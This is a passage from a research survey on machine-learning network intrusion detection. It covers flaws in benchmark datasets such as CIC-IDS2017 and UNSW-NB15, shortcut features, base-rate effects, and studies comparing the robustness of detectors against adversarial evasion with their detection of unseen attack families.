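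*Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) tests attacks on a malware detector in commercial use. Its attack uses gradients to choose which parts of a file to change, but the paper suggests that a real attacker could do much the same by trying random changes and keeping the best. The attacker would still need a score for each attempt, which is easier to get for a file than for traffic passing a detector on someone else's network.

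## Audits of the datasets and of evaluation practice

Most of the experiments described so far use their dataset's records and labels without checking them. Several research groups have examined the data by reading the documentation, reprocessing the recorded packets or testing how well a very simple detector could do. They found faults that can make a detector look more or less vulnerable to evasion than it is.

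### The simulated traffic behind the KDD data

McHugh (2000), in *Testing Intrusion Detection Systems*, criticised Lincoln Laboratory's evaluations of 1998 and 1999, mainly because the laboratory had not validated its simulated traffic. The laboratory described the benign traffic as similar to that of Air Force bases but published few statistics to support this. It also did not show that a detector would raise as many false alarms on simulated traffic as on real traffic. Real networks carry many odd but harmless packets that can look suspicious, and McHugh found no evidence that the simulation included them.

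The traffic was also light for a base with hundreds of workstations. On the four training days that McHugh checked, it averaged between 9 and 51 kilobits per second, compared with about 500 for a university building with about 100 workstations. The simulation had 114 user-to-root attacks and only 64 probes, although probes were by far the most common attacks reported in practice. McHugh did not show that any of this had changed the results, but argued that the evaluators were responsible for ruling it out.

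Mahoney and Chan (2003), in *An Analysis of the 1999 DARPA/Lincoln Laboratory Evaluation Data*, found artefacts in the dataset, including one in the time to live (TTL), a counter that each router lowers by one so that lost packets eventually expire. The TTL in many attack packets was exactly one lower than in benign packets. They believe this happened because the laboratory generated attacks and benign traffic on different physical machines. A detector could use this difference to flag attack packets without learning anything about the attacks themselves.

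To measure how much such artefacts help, they built a detector that "could not possibly work". It reads one byte of the packet that opens a TCP connection and raises an alarm if that byte has a value it never had in the training traffic. They tested it on two weeks of simulated traffic with 177 attacks, then mixed real traffic from a university server into the training and test data.

| Byte examined | Simulated traffic: attacks detected | False alarms | Mixed traffic: attacks detected | False alarms |
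|---|---|---|---|---|
| Third byte of the source address | 79 | 43 | 0 | 0 |
| TTL | 24 | 4 | 5 | 43 |
| First byte of the TCP window size | 15 | 2 | 7 | 112 |

The best version detected 45% of the attacks, which is comparable to the top four systems in the official 1999 evaluation. Those systems detected 40% to 55% of the attacks they were designed to find. It worked because only 29 outside addresses opened connections in the simulated training traffic, so a new address was usually an attacker's. The university server received connections from 24,924 addresses, and new ones kept appearing.

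These results do not apply directly to detectors trained on KDD Cup 99 or NSL-KDD. Those datasets come from the 1998 simulation, and their 41 features include neither the TTL nor the source address. But the simulation left other artefacts in them, such as the almost entirely benign IRC traffic that Sheatsley and colleagues found.

### Flow and label errors in CIC-IDS2017

CIC-IDS2017 was designed to avoid the faults of older datasets. *Troubleshooting an Intrusion Detection Dataset* (Engelen, Rimmer and Joosen, 2021) examined the dataset's packets and the source code of CICFlowMeter and found two main problems.

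The first is how CICFlowMeter detects the end of a connection. Each side of a TCP connection sends a packet marked FIN when it has finished sending, and the connection closes only after both have done so. CICFlowMeter ended the flow at the first FIN and recorded the remaining packets as a new flow with the same label. These leftover flows, which usually contain two packets, make up 25.9% of the dataset.

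The second problem is that the creators labelled flows as attacks based on their addresses and time, without checking their content. Many "attack" flows are therefore failed or empty connections. For example, the botnet's controller rejected two out of three connection attempts from infected machines.

Engelen and colleagues repaired the program and rebuilt the flows. They added a separate label, "attempted", for attack flows that carried no data from the sender. In total, they rebuilt or relabelled more than 20% of the original data. They then trained a random forest on each version of the dataset, counting attempted attacks as benign.

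| Class | Original flows | Corrected flows | Original F1 | Corrected F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Botnet | 1,956 | 738 | 0.60 | 0.99 |
| Password guessing on a website | 1,507 | 151 | 0.77 | 0.95 |
| Cross-site scripting | 652 | 27 | 0.18 | 0.79 |
| Slowhttptest (denial of service) | 5,499 | 1,742 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Port scan | 158,842 | 159,023 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| Weighted average of all classes | – | – | 0.99 | 0.99 |

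The average did not change because the largest classes dominate it. The score for cross-site scripting, which plants malicious code in web pages, is based on only about seven test flows. Part of the improvement comes from the new labels, since a detector that classifies an empty botnet connection as benign is now scored as correct.

The published table lists 447,362 attempted flows, but this figure appears to be a mistake. It is exactly the number of benign flows that disappeared when the team repaired the program, and the attack classes lost only about 9,100 flows when the team introduced the new label.

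Lanvin and colleagues (2022), in *Errors in the CICIDS2017 dataset and the significant differences in detection performances*, also reported duplicated packets, misordered packets and unlabelled attacks. Liu, Engelen and colleagues (2022), in *Error Prevalence in NIDS datasets*, found many more errors in CIC-IDS2017 and CSE-CIC-IDS2018, including faults in how the datasets' creators had carried out the attacks. They published a rebuilt dataset and the rules they had used to label it.

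Pekar and Jozsa (2024), in *Evaluating ML-Based Anomaly Detection Across Datasets of Varied Integrity*, compared five versions of CIC-IDS2017, including two they built with a different program. Lanvin's version has 64,185 port-scan flows on the Thursday, about 18% of that day's traffic, that are not labelled as scans in either the original or Engelen's version. The repaired CICFlowMeter also introduced an error that left some flows with more than 100 closing packets.

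Pekar and Jozsa also question one of the corrections. Commercial tools usually end a flow at the first FIN, as the original CICFlowMeter did, even though the TCP standard says otherwise. A detector that gets its flows from such a tool might receive leftovers much like those that Engelen and colleagues removed.

Pekar and Jozsa's random forest scored consistently well on all five versions, which fits the unchanged average that Engelen and colleagues found. This does not show that the errors are harmless, because a classifier trained and tested on the same faulty data can score well by learning the faults. Pekar and Jozsa warn that high scores can hide flaws in the data.

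### Design faults in seven datasets

Correcting the labels does not help if the recorded attacks are all alike. Flood, Engelen and colleagues (2024), in *Bad Design Smells in Benchmark NIDS Datasets*, examined more than 65 attack classes in seven datasets, including UNSW-NB15, both CIC datasets, Bot-IoT and CTU-13. They left out the KDD datasets because researchers had long known them to be faulty. They describe six recurring faults:

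- The attacks in a class vary too little.
- A feature unrelated to the attack separates the classes.
- It is unclear what a class contains or why.
- A failed attack leaves almost identical flows.
- Network problems, such as lost packets, add meaningless variation.
- Labels are wrong.

The team looked for the second fault by training a random forest on one feature at a time. A single feature gave an F1 score that rounded to 1.00 on several CIC-IDS2017 classes, including the botnet and two denial-of-service attacks.

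Flood and colleagues also reviewed 38 papers that use these datasets, most from leading security conferences. Almost none showed signs that anyone had looked at the packets. Some classes consist partly of attacks on closed ports, which could not have worked, but none of the papers mentions this.

More recent reviews find similar problems. *Network Intrusion Datasets* (2025) lists wrong timestamps, duplicated entries and features whose value never changes, and notes that dataset creators could avoid many of these errors. *Deep Learning for Contextualized NetFlow-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) says that the faults described by Flood and colleagues correlate strongly with poor performance in real networks. This claim goes further than the experiments by Flood and colleagues, which used benchmark data.

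### Shortcut features

In UNSW-NB15, the protocol and TTL alone separate malicious from benign traffic with 98% accuracy. Flood and colleagues think this is because the TTL reveals a machine's operating system, and the attacked machines ran a different mix of systems from those receiving benign traffic.

They used this to build a trivial attack that changes every malicious record to UDP and gives it timing and TTL values typical of benign traffic. The attack requires no gradients or knowledge of the model. They compared it with the adaptive JSMA of Sheatsley and colleagues, whose rules also allow a change from TCP to UDP.

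| Success rate on UNSW-NB15 | Neural network the attack was made for | Other neural networks | Decision tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive JSMA | 100% | 79% | 17% |
| Trivial attack | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Flood and colleagues conclude that researchers cannot use UNSW-NB15 to tell whether one attack of this kind is better than another. The dataset can also make detectors look more vulnerable than they would be if trained on data without the shortcut. Alhajjar and colleagues let the attacks change the TTL freely, which may help explain why random changes worked so well on UNSW-NB15 in their experiments.

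A shortcut can also make a detector look safer than it is. All the denial-of-service attacks in CIC-IDS2017 request the same web page, so 97% of the server's replies are within 1% of 11,595 bytes. No benign flow has a reply of that size. A careful researcher does not let the attack change the size of the server's replies, so a detector that relies on reply size would resist every attack in the experiment. A real attacker, however, could evade it by requesting a different page.

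Initial window size, which a computer announces when it opens a connection, can have the same effect. In CSE-CIC-IDS2018, this feature alone identifies the flooding attack DoS Hulk almost perfectly. In CIC-IDS2017, a forest trained on the same feature classified no DoS Hulk flows correctly, so the link does not come from how the attack works. *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* keeps both this feature and the server's replies fixed, so such shortcuts may explain some of its detectors' resistance.

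### Near-identical flows in the training and test sets

Researchers usually split a dataset at random. If an attack tool opened thousands of nearly identical connections, some go into the training set and others into the test set, so a detector can score well by recognising near-copies of connections it was trained on.

Corrected data still contain duplicate flows and identical flows with conflicting labels. *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* started with 2.1 million complete flows from the version by Liu and colleagues and removed 384,774 (18%) that were exact duplicates or had the same features as a flow with a different label. Only 7,695 port-scan flows remained, compared with about 159,000 in the version by Engelen and colleagues. Near-duplicate flows stayed in.

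Near-identical flows can affect an attack experiment in several ways:

- **The baseline looks too good.** The detector catches almost every unaltered attack, so the experiment attributes nearly all later misses to the alterations. On more varied traffic, the detector would have missed some of those attacks anyway.
- **The detector may look too robust.** If the flows of an attack form a tight group far from benign traffic, the decision boundary can lie anywhere in the wide gap between them. A small change then rarely crosses it. More varied attacks would fill part of the gap.
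- **The detector may look too fragile.** A model that has learned only one narrow version of an attack may classify anything slightly different as benign.
- **Transfer looks too easy.** Researchers often give the attacker a separate half of the data to train a surrogate. If both halves contain nearly the same flows, the attacker in effect has the detector's training data.
- **Retraining looks too effective.** Altered copies of training flows closely resemble altered copies of test flows, so the retrained model has almost seen the test.

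Splitting the data by time reduces the overlap between training and test data. *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* trained on the earliest 70% of each attack family and tested on the rest. With this split, a convolutional network's lowest detection rate under attack fell from 91% to 80%, while a random forest's fell only from 99.8% to 98.5%.

More varied data would help too. Flood and colleagues generated new flooding traffic using 60 combinations of page size and network speed. In the most uniform group of DoS Hulk flows in CIC-IDS2017, 98% of the sampled pairs were nearly identical, compared with 62% in the new traffic.

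### Wrong labels

Some records labelled as attacks are harmless. In TON IoT, a dataset of traffic from connected devices, 55% of the working flows in the denial-of-service class are ordinary domain name lookups. If an adversarial attack alters such a flow and the detector classifies it as benign, the result is counted as a successful evasion even though the flow was never malicious, which inflates the evasion rate.

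Attacks labelled as benign can also inflate the measured success rate of evasion attacks. The original CIC-IDS2017 labels tens of thousands of port scans as normal traffic. A detector trained on it may learn to classify some scans as harmless, and an attacker then only has to make a scan resemble those.

Failed attacks in a dataset can lower the evasion rate. Engelen and colleagues found that their random forest detected botnet traffic in the original data partly by RST packets, which a machine sends to refuse or abort a connection. The model had learned to detect failed connections instead of botnets. An adversarial attack that is not allowed to change this feature may leave most of these records detected, although a working botnet connection would not contain the RST packet.

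A shortcut can also hide wrong labels, as Flood and colleagues found when they reran CADE, a method for recognising traffic unlike anything in the training data. The original experiment used CSE-CIC-IDS2018 and kept the recording time as a feature. CADE had to recognise infiltration, an attack from a compromised machine inside the network, as a new class.

| F1 score for infiltration | Original data | Corrected data |
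|---|---|---|
| With the time of recording | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Without it | 0.05 | 1.00 |

Each attack in this dataset took place within a short period, so the time alone was enough to recognise it. Without the time, the method failed on the original data but worked on the corrected data. For password guessing over SSH, a protocol for remote logins, the correction instead lowered the F1 score from 0.87 to 0.50 when the time was included.

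### Evaluation pitfalls and rare attacks

Researchers can evaluate a detector badly even with perfect data. *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* cites two papers on this problem. Sommer and Paxson (2010) explain why machine learning has difficulty finding new kinds of attack in network traffic. Arp and colleagues (2022) list common mistakes that inflate results in security research, including data snooping and inappropriate baselines.

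Data snooping occurs when a model benefits from information it would not have in deployment. It probably explains why Haroon's retrained decision tree scored perfectly on altered records.

LUCID, a neural network that detects denial-of-service attacks, takes 100 inputs from each flow and reached 99.7% accuracy on CIC-IDS2017. Flood and colleagues got the same accuracy from a simpler baseline, a random forest with three features. LUCID may still be better on more varied traffic, but this test cannot show it. Similarly, an attack experiment without a random-noise control cannot show that the attack works better than random noise.

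Another common problem is the share of attacks in the test data. Suppose a network carries a million flows, 100 of which are malicious, and a detector has a 99% detection rate and a 1% false-positive rate. It flags 99 of the 100 malicious flows and 9,999 of the 999,900 benign ones. Fewer than 1% of its alerts are for real attacks.

In general, if a share *p* of the traffic is malicious, the detection rate is *d* and the false-positive rate is *f*, the share of alerts that are correct is

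*pd* / (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

The official NSL-KDD test set has about 12,800 malicious and 9,700 benign records, so *p* is 0.57. The same detector would raise about 12,700 correct alerts and 97 false ones, so more than 99% of its alerts would be correct.

| | NSL-KDD test set | Network with 100 attacks per million flows |
|---|---|---|
| Correct alerts | about 12,700 | 99 |
| False alerts | 97 | 9,999 |
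| Share of alerts that are correct | 99.2% | 1.0% |

Attacks were less common in the original simulation than in the dataset's records, because every connection in a flood becomes a separate record. McHugh counts about 300 attacks over ten weeks, or three to four a day.

For half of the alerts on the million-flow network to be correct, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.01%. An operator usually lowers this rate by raising the detector's alert threshold, which makes evasion easier. In the earlier logistic regression example, the attacker had to reduce a malicious record's probability from 0.71 to below 0.5. At a threshold of 0.9, the record would pass unaltered. Experiments on balanced data with a threshold of 0.5 can therefore overstate how much an attacker has to change.

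Successful evasion would also be hard to notice on such a network. If an attack reduced the detection rate from 99% to 50%, the number of alerts would fall only from 10,098 to 10,049.

### What flawed benchmarks are still good for

The critics still think these datasets are worth keeping. McHugh called the Lincoln Laboratory data the only substantial collection that allowed repeatable comparisons. Mahoney and Chan point out that nobody can reproduce results on private data, and suggest mixing real traffic into the simulation instead of abandoning it. Flood and colleagues write that the research community should be grateful for public datasets, and that a design fault does not automatically invalidate a result.

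Results are comparable only if researchers use the same data in the same way. Researchers split NSL-KDD differently, and CIC-IDS2017 exists in at least five versions, which Pekar and Jozsa compared. Flood and colleagues warn that teams no longer share a benchmark when each finds and removes a different set of errors.

The results of a comparison may also hold only for the dataset it used. McHugh quotes Stephen Moshier, an early speech recognition researcher, who found that switching test collections generally changed the results until the collections became much larger. Attack studies have a similar problem, since classifiers rank differently in robustness from one dataset to another.

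Another defence is that failure on an easy test still counts against a detector. If a detector cannot recognise the repetitive floods in CIC-IDS2017, there is little reason to expect it to recognise more varied ones. This is a good argument about unaltered traffic, provided that the labels are right. However, the random forest's F1 score of 0.60 on botnet traffic was largely due to flaws in the data.

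The argument is weaker for evasion, because a dataset that makes attacks easy to detect can also make them easy to disguise, as the protocol and TTL features do in UNSW-NB15. A successful evasion there shows that the trained detector is fragile, but the same algorithm might resist better if trained on data without these shortcuts.

The argument is more useful for testing defences. If altered records still get past a defended detector on one of these datasets, the developer has good reason to doubt the defence, as long as the records are valid and the labels are correct. If the detector catches the altered records, it may be relying on a shortcut that the attack was not allowed to change.

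## Tests of whether benchmark robustness predicts detection of new attacks

Some researchers use altered versions of known attacks to estimate how well a detector would cope with new ones, because labelled examples of new attacks are scarce by definition and altered copies of old ones are easy to make. They reason that a detector that still flags the altered copies will also flag attacks it has never seen. But an altered flow stays close to the original attack, whereas a new kind of attack may produce flows unlike any in the training data.

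Abdulhamid Zaro tested this inference in *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization*, published in November 2026. Zaro had planned to use altered attacks in place of new ones, and included some unseen attacks only to check that this worked. It did not, and the mismatch became the subject of the study.

### Leaving one attack family out

Zaro used the corrected version of CIC-IDS2017 and grouped its attacks into six families: DoS, distributed DoS (DDoS), port scans, password guessing, botnets and web attacks. To simulate a new attack, Zaro trained the detector on benign traffic and five of the families, then measured how many flows of the sixth it flagged. Zaro repeated this with each family left out in turn and averaged the six results. The network and the recording software stayed the same, so the test isolates the effect of leaving a family out of training.

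The four detectors were a random forest, XGBoost, a small convolutional network and a transformer (a neural network that weighs the features of a record against each other). Zaro set each detector's threshold so that about 1% of benign flows would raise an alert, and ran every experiment with five random seeds, which changed the sampled flows and the models' starting points.

To measure robustness, Zaro trained the detectors on all six families and attacked them. The attacks could change 42 of the 82 features, mainly the size, number and timing of the packets that the attacker sends, along with totals and averages for the whole flow. The budget applies on a logarithmic scale. For a feature with value x, it lets the attacker multiply or divide 1 + |x| by up to

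exp(εσ)

where σ is the feature's standard deviation on that scale. For the median feature, this factor is 1.9 at an ε of 0.2 and 5.0 at 0.5. If 300 bytes is the original value of such a feature, the attacker can move it to anywhere between about 160 and 570 at the smaller budget, and between about 60 and 1,500 at the larger.

The attacks included FGSM and PGD through a surrogate model, white-box PGD on the two neural networks, and SimBA, which changes one feature at a time and keeps changes that lower the detector's attack score. Zaro also attacked the forest and XGBoost with a search that tries values just above and below the trees' thresholds. The robustness score is the lowest detection rate under any of these attacks at budgets up to 0.2.

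### High robustness and low detection of unseen families

| Detector | Known attacks, unaltered | Known attacks, worst case at ε ≤ 0.2 | Unseen families, average | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 100.0% | 99.7% | 76.2% | 23.5 |
| XGBoost | 100.0% | 99.7% | 40.2% | 59.5 |
| Convolutional network | 99.9% | 90.9% | 25.8% | 65.0 |
| Transformer | 99.9% | 94.6% | 22.8% | 71.8 |

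Every detector scored higher on robustness than on detection of unseen attack families, in every seed. Robustness was also a poor guide for choosing a detector, because the forest and XGBoost were equally robust but the forest caught almost twice as many flows from unseen families. The rank correlation between robustness and detection of unseen families was 0.60, but with only four detectors, a correlation at least that high would arise by chance about one time in five.

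The averages hide large differences between families:

| Unseen family | Random forest | XGBoost | Convolutional network | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoS | 98.8% | 97.9% | 4.3% | 3.8% |
| DDoS | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Port scans | 48.1% | 9.7% | 5.8% | 6.9% |
| Password guessing | 57.3% | 4.2% | 0.0% | 2.3% |
| Botnets | 94.0% | 20.6% | 28.5% | 17.6% |
| Web attacks | 58.8% | 8.7% | 16.3% | 6.2% |

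The perfect scores are probably because DDoS traffic resembles the DoS floods the detectors had trained on. Without that row, the averages fall to 71%, 28%, 11% and 7%. The resemblance did not help the neural networks in the opposite direction, as they missed about 96% of DoS flows after training on DDoS.

The results also depend heavily on the random seed. The forest caught 81% to 85% of unseen port scans in two seeds and 23% to 26% in the other three. The transformer caught 88% of unseen botnet flows in one seed and none in the other four. The botnet and web attack rows are the least reliable, because they come from only 221 and 32 test flows per seed.

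Part of the gap could come from how Zaro averaged the results. The robustness score pools all flows, so floods dominate it, while the average for unseen families gives web attacks the same weight as DoS. Averaging robustness by family leaves gaps of 23 to 66 points. Weighting the unseen families by their number of flows narrows them to between 15 and 57 points, but the gaps remain positive in every seed.

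Detection depended heavily on the alert threshold. XGBoost had an AUC of 0.95 for unseen port scans but flagged only 10% of them. It gave most of the scans higher attack scores than most benign flows, but lower scores than the top 1% of benign flows, the range that would trigger an administrator's alerts.

Two detectors that learned only from benign traffic, and so had seen no attacks in training, missed most attack flows at the same 1% false-positive rate. An isolation forest, which looks for records that are easy to separate from the rest, caught 10.5% of the attack flows on average, and an autoencoder caught 4.6%. Benign traffic contains many odd flows, and an attack triggers an alert only if it looks stranger than nearly all of them.

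*Unsupervised Anomaly Detectors to Detect Intrusions in the Current Threat Landscape* (2020) reports more favourable results for such detectors. It tests 17 algorithms on 11 datasets. On six of the datasets, the best algorithm had a Matthews correlation coefficient above 0.8, where 1 means perfect predictions and 0 means guessing. Picking the best of 17 algorithms for each dataset is a more generous test than Zaro's, which used two algorithms and a fixed alert rate.

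Zaro also retrained the forest and XGBoost to classify attacks by family and to raise an alert when they had low confidence that a flow was benign. This raised XGBoost's average on unseen families to 52.7% but lowered the forest's to 67.0%.

### The convolutional network at a larger budget

At an ε of 0.5, which Zaro regards as a stress test rather than a realistic attack, white-box PGD cut the convolutional network's detection rate to 22.0%, and SimBA cut it to 18.7%. Random changes of the same size left it at 96.7%, so the drop came from the direction of the changes. The transformer fell to 66.7% under SimBA, while the forest and XGBoost stayed above 99%.

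The network's 18.7% is lower than its 25.8% on unseen families, so robustness at this budget would understate its ability to detect new attacks. A robustness score depends on the budget the researcher chooses, and that choice has no connection to how different the next attack will be.

### Altered flows that break the rules of arithmetic

Zaro checked the altered flows against eight identities, such as bytes per second equalling total bytes divided by duration. All the unaltered test flows satisfied them. After the attacks, an average of 74% to 93% of flows broke each identity, depending on the attack and its budget. Even at an ε of 0.05, the average was 74% to 81%. Most of the altered flows in the main experiment therefore could not have come from real traffic.

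Zaro then repeated the attacks and recalculated the dependent features after every step.

| Detection rate | Worst case at ε ≤ 0.2, original | Repaired | SimBA at ε = 0.5, original | Repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 99.8% | 99.8% | 99.8% | 99.7% |
| XGBoost | 99.8% | 99.8% | 99.3% | 99.4% |
| Convolutional network | 90.9% | 94.3% | 18.7% | 20.7% |
| Transformer | 94.6% | 93.2% | 66.7% | 65.6% |

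The repairs made little difference, and none of the changes under SimBA at an ε of 0.5 was statistically significant. The trees' worst-case figures are 0.1 points higher than in the main table because Zaro did not repeat the threshold search with repairs.

### Proving that a forest cannot be fooled

A failed search does not prove that no evasion exists, but for tree ensembles a solver can provide such a proof. Zaro used a method that Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph (2015) introduced in *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers*. It turns every test in the trees, such as "bytes sent below 500", into a variable that is either 0 or 1, and does the same for every leaf, the end point of a path through a tree. Linear constraints then require four things:

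- The tests agree with each other, so a value below 200 is also below 500.
- Each tree ends in exactly one leaf.
- That leaf matches the results of the tests on the path to it.
- The combined score of all the leaves is too low to raise an alert.

The solver either finds values that satisfy every constraint, which describe an evading record, or proves that there are none.

In an invented example, three trees vote on a flow that sends 300 bytes, and the attacker can change this to anything from 160 to 570. The first tree votes "benign" above 500 bytes and the second below 200. The third votes "benign" only if the server replies with more than 10,000 bytes, but the reply here is 4,500 bytes, and the attacker cannot change it. The attacker can win either of the first two votes but not both, so no permitted change produces a benign majority.

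The problem is NP-complete, so no known method solves every case quickly, but the solver settled nearly all of Zaro's cases. At an ε of 0.2, the forest's detection rate against the best possible attack was between 99.8% and 99.9%, and XGBoost's rounded to 100.0%. At 0.5, the forest's rate was between 98.8% and 99.3%, and XGBoost's was between 99.3% and 99.7%. In roughly 20,000 cases, the solver found 55 evasions and left 49 undecided. The ranges allow for the undecided cases.

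These figures are slightly inconsistent with the simpler threshold search, which reduced XGBoost's detection rate to 99.7% at an ε of 0.2. No search can beat the best possible attack on the same flows within the same limits, so the two experiments must have differed slightly, perhaps in rounding. The discrepancy is too small to affect the conclusion.

The solver did not have to satisfy the eight arithmetic identities. This makes the proofs stronger, because if no flow within the limits evades the detector, then none that satisfies the identities does either.

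### Why other studies found forests easy to fool

Kantchelian and colleagues used the same method but came to the opposite conclusion. They trained models to distinguish handwritten 2s from 6s and looked for the smallest change that would fool each one. Boosted trees and random forests could be fooled by smaller changes than any of the other models, including logistic regression, a support vector machine and a neural network.

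Random forests have also failed on network traffic. *Hardening Random Forest Cyber Detectors Against Adversarial Attacks* (2019) trained a separate forest for each of six botnet families in CTU-13, then added fixed amounts to the duration, bytes and packets of the malicious flows and updated the features that depend on them. This attack used no search and no knowledge of the model, yet it reduced the average detection rate from 96.8% to 25.7%.

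| Study | Data | Features open to change | Size of change | Result for forests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zaro | corrected CIC-IDS2017 | 42 of 82 | typical feature at most about doubled | 99.7% detected |
| *Hardening Random Forest Cyber Detectors* | CTU-13 botnets | up to 4 of 20, plus those that depend on them | up to 120 seconds, 1,024 bytes and 100 packets added | 25.7% detected |
| *Categorical Robustness Assessment* | ACI-IoT-2023 | 30 inputs, including a flow identifier and the time | 0.01 standard deviations | about 27% accuracy |
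| Kantchelian and colleagues | images of digits | all 784 pixels | smallest that works | among the easiest models to fool |

The features probably account for much of the difference. Zaro removed addresses, ports and timestamps, and did not let the attacks change the server's replies, while the botnet study allowed changes to incoming bytes. Zaro suspects that many of the trees' tests use features that the attacks could not change, but did not check this. Retraining the forest on only the 42 changeable features and running the solver again would show how much this matters.

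The budgets differ too. Adding 100 packets to a flow of four gives it 26 times as many packets, far more than Zaro's main budget allows for a typical feature. But this cannot be the whole explanation, because the botnet detectors caught fewer than half of the altered flows on average at every step size, even the smallest, which added one second, byte or packet.

The alert threshold may also have helped Zaro's forest. The forest separates known attacks from benign traffic so well that its false alert rate would probably be far below 1% at the usual threshold of 0.5. If so, the threshold must be lower to reach 1%, and an attacker has to make many more than half of the trees classify the attack as benign. Zaro does not test how the proofs change with the threshold.

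### A second dataset and the study's limits

Zaro repeated the main experiment on a corrected version of CSE-CIC-IDS2018, with three seeds and without the transformer. Worst-case detection at budgets up to 0.2 was 99.8% for the forest, 99.1% for XGBoost and 96.3% for the convolutional network. Average detection of unseen families was 83.3%, 71.0% and 28.5%, respectively. The gap between the two measures was smaller than in the main experiment for the forest (16.5 points) and XGBoost (28.1 points), but not for the network (67.9 points). The forest detected nearly every flow from four of the six unseen families, but only 45% of port scans and 56% of web attacks.

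Both datasets come from the same institute and describe similar network attacks, so two results in the same direction are weaker evidence than they would be from unrelated datasets. The adversarial attacks edit flow records and produce no packets. Some of the 42 features, such as bytes per second for the whole flow, depend partly on the victim's replies. Preventing the attacker from changing these features could only raise robustness and widen the gap.

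Other limits could make the true gap smaller. No solver checked the neural networks, so a better attack might lower their robustness scores. Larger networks might detect more unseen attacks. Zaro did not test adversarial training, which leaves open whether a defence against altered attacks also improves detection of new ones.

### Unseen families in UNSW-NB15

An earlier experiment had more encouraging results on unseen attacks. In *From Zero-Shot Machine Learning to Zero-Day Attack Detection*, Sarhan, Layeghy and colleagues (2021) removed each of the nine attack families in UNSW-NB15 from the training data in turn. They tested a multilayer perceptron and a random forest on the original features, then on NetFlow features, a different set of flow statistics computed from the same packets.

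| Detection rate for unseen family | Perceptron, original features | Forest, original features | Perceptron, NetFlow | Forest, NetFlow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploits | 90.3% | 94.4% | 81.5% | 59.3% |
| Fuzzers | 20.1% | 14.8% | 76.2% | 51.3% |
| DoS | 92.8% | 96.9% | 90.7% | 93.7% |
| Backdoors | 99.0% | 99.6% | 97.3% | 99.5% |
| Average of all nine | 85.5% | 80.7% | 92.5% | 87.4% |

Sarhan and colleagues conclude that trained detectors can catch most new attacks. For comparison, they cite a test by Holm in which the signature-based detector Snort caught 17% of attacks that its rules did not cover. Sarhan and colleagues' averages count every attack family equally. On the original features, the forest caught only 59% of the "generic" family, which makes up two-thirds of the attack flows. Weighting by flows lowers the forest's average to about 65%.

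The dataset may explain why these results are better than Zaro's. Its attack families overlap, so removing one may leave similar attacks in the training data. Campos (2026), in *An Empirical Evaluation of Validation Practices for Machine Learning-Based Network Intrusion Detection*, found that a forest trained on all the families often labelled DoS and shellcode flows as exploits. A detector that relies on the dataset's protocol and TTL shortcut can also flag a new family without recognising anything about the attack. A looser threshold does not explain the difference, because the false-positive rates were below 1%.

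To explain the failures, Sarhan and colleagues measured how much each feature's distribution differed between the training data and the full test data. They used the Wasserstein distance, the least total movement needed to turn one distribution into another. On the original features, the average distance was about 0.2 for most attack families, 0.5 for exploits and fuzzers, and 1.0 for generic attacks. They argue that the more distant families are harder to detect.

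The evidence is mixed, since the perceptron detected 90% of unseen exploits and 96% of unseen generic attacks. The distance also depends on family size, because removing a large family changes the training data more than removing a small one. Generic attacks, exploits and fuzzers are the three largest families in the dataset.

### What counts as a new attack

Detection rates for "new" attacks vary widely, partly because researchers define "new" differently. *Multi-Level Distributional Entropy from Flow Summary Statistics for Explainable Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) leaves both botnets and infiltration out of training on CIC-IDS2017. Its random forest and its gradient-boosting model, LightGBM, caught none of the 159 unseen attack flows. The weighted F1 score still exceeded 0.97 because 99.9% of the test flows were benign. The forest's AUC was 0.43, worse than guessing, so a different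 threshold would not have helped. Zaro's random forest, by contrast, caught 94% of unseen botnet flows.

At the other extreme, *A Cross-Dataset based Zero-Day Intrusion Detection System* (2026) reports 99.07% accuracy on novel attacks. But it labels a record as a new attack if the record's distance score is above the 80th percentile, so the accuracy measures how well the system reproduces that rule. This is little evidence of how well it would detect attacks that nobody has seen.

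Researchers can use NSL-KDD to test detection of new attacks because some attack types occur only in its test set. *Jev-IDS* (2026) counts 300 flows of these types in a sample of 1,126 attacks, or 27%. Most of the experiments on NSL-KDD report a single rate for familiar and new types together, which hides any difference between them.

### Training on one network and testing on another

Cross-dataset tests are harder in one respect than tests that leave out an attack family, because the benign traffic changes as well as the attacks. Campos trained detectors on the original CIC-IDS2017 and tested them on the original CSE-CIC-IDS2018, then did the reverse.

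| Trained on | Tested on | Detector | Detection rate | Share of alerts that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 2018 | Random forest | 68.3% | 89.7% |
| 2017 | 2018 | XGBoost | 23.5% | 99.6% |
| 2018 | 2017 | Random forest | 40.1% | 53.8% |
| 2018 | 2017 | XGBoost | 29.5% | 25.6% |

The two datasets contain similar attacks, made largely with the same tools, so these are mostly failures to recognise familiar attacks on a different network. Catillo, Pecchia and Villano (2022), in *Transferability of machine learning models learned from public intrusion detection datasets*, trained models on CIC-IDS2017 and tested them on new traffic containing the same mixture of denial-of-service attacks plus some variants. They similarly found that perfect scores on the public data may not carry over.

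Faulty labels can make generalisation look worse than it is. Campos also kept whole attack campaigns out of training within a single dataset. On the original CIC-IDS2017, the best F1 score for separating attacks from benign traffic fell from above 0.99 with a random split to 0.60 with campaigns held out. On the corrected version, the held-out score was 0.95. Holding out campaigns is an easier test than Zaro's, because other attacks of the same family can remain in the training data.

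A mismatch between the datasets' features can have the same effect. In *Cross-datasets evaluation of machine learning models for intrusion detection systems*, Al-Riyami, Lisitsa and Coenen re-examined their earlier experiment with NSL-KDD and gureKDD, a dataset that follows the KDD specification. Models that scored an F1 of about 0.99 within one dataset had scored at most 0.36 on the other. The main cause was the service feature, which has 70 possible labels in NSL-KDD and 24 in gureKDD. For example, web traffic has one label in gureKDD but four in NSL-KDD, depending on the port.

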